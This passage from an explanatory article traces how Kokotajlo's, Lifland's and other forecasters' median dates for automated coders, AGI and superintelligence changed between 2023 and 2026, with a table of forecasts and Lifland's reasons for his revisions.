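Kokotajlo kept 2027 as his median for some time. Looking back on 2024 in the comments, he wrote that AIs had improved faster than he expected on the tests he cared about most, including METR's research tasks, but that big new models had appeared more slowly. Overall, his views hadn't changed much. His median had moved to 2028 by the time AI 2027 came out.

Lifland told AXRP in early 2026 that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had since moved to 2030. His median was 2029 for an automated coder, the new model's term for an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI was still around 2028 or 2029, and he gave roughly a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. In November 2023 he had given even odds that nearly all remote jobs would be automated by about the same date.

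Lifland's own forecast has moved in both directions. A year before AI 2027 came out, he expected AGI in the mid-2030s. METR's time horizons and his work on the first forecasting model brought this forward to about 2031, but by early 2026 he was back at 2035. He described his shift since publication as one to three years, although for AGI the figures he gave imply four. (The new model's website at first displayed Lifland's results, and journalists reported them as Kokotajlo's, so the team began displaying Kokotajlo's instead.)

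| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | Automated coder | 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | AGI | 2030 |
| Lifland | April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| Lifland | April 2025 | AGI | About 2031 |
| Lifland | Early 2026 | Automated coder | 2032 |
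| Lifland | Early 2026 | AGI | 2035 |
| Lifland | Early 2026 | Superintelligence | About 2036 |
| Cotra | November 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | About 2036 |
| Erdil | November 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | About 2063 |
| Erdil | April 2025 | AI can do everything remote | About 2045 |

Lifland's forecast moved from 2030 for the superhuman coder to 2032 for the automated coder. The automated coder is an easier milestone, so the two-year difference understates how much later he now expects coding to be automated.

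The gap between two median dates can also be longer than the median time between the events. Lifland's median dates for an automated coder and AGI are three years apart, but his median for the time between them is only 1.25 years. The time to an automated coder and the time from there to AGI could each be much longer than expected but not much shorter, so the median of their total is longer than the sum of their medians.

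Lifland also now expects a slower intelligence explosion, and is much less certain about its speed. His median for going from an automated coder to superintelligence is two years, with about a 20% chance that it takes more than ten. The takeoff supplement he wrote with Kokotajlo had a median of about a year, but started from a superhuman coder, which is more capable than an automated coder. The slower forecast fits his view that later dates and slower explosions go together.

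His reasons for the later dates have more to do with the model than with disappointing AI systems. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt the model, it found that the old one had overstated how much early AIs would speed up research. Meanwhile, Lifland had become more confident that time horizons would follow the kind of accelerating curve that titotal criticised. He gave such curves a 45% probability in the first model and gives them 90% in the new one. He argues that AIs should eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, which would make their time horizon infinite, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity.

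He also thinks the later doublings should be easier. An AI that can complete a 100-year project already has most of the planning and error-correcting skills it would need for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many new skills. He set the rate of acceleration mostly from this intuition, with some weight on past data. The intuition makes it reasonable to expect acceleration at some point, but the date still depends on a guess about when the acceleration becomes strong.

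By early 2026, new evidence was already leading Lifland to consider earlier dates again. He mentioned the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the revenue growth Anthropic had reported for its coding tool, Claude Code. He said he might move his AGI forecast to 2034 and his forecast for the automated coder somewhat earlier. The team's update that April moved both men's dates part of the way back toward their earlier forecasts.

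### How far apart are they now?

In November 2023, Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts were about 36 years apart. By April 2025 the gap had fallen to about 17 years, almost entirely because Erdil had moved his forecast earlier. Kokotajlo's shift to 2030 narrowed the gap by another two years, and the April 2026 update reversed part of that change. Erdil's forecast of 2045 and Besiroglu's of 2040 or 2041 both predate the AI systems of 2026, which makes these comparisons less reliable.

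Erdil's large revision doesn't mean Kokotajlo was right. In November 2023, Kokotajlo expected his milestone in four years, and in early 2026 he still expected AGI in about four years. His definition had become somewhat stricter, but AI had also improved enormously in the meantime. Erdil had come to expect faster progress, while Kokotajlo had accepted that the last part of the path to AGI would take longer than he once thought.

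Lifland doubts that companies can keep increasing compute and hiring researchers at the recent pace in the 2030s. Besiroglu gave Patel much the same reason for doubting that AI would keep gaining big capabilities every three years. If AGI hasn't arrived by the time this growth slows, Lifland expects a long wait, so he gives about a 25% chance that even an automated coder won't exist until around 2040 or later. In early 2026, his median for AGI was only five or six years earlier than Besiroglu's date for automating all remote work.
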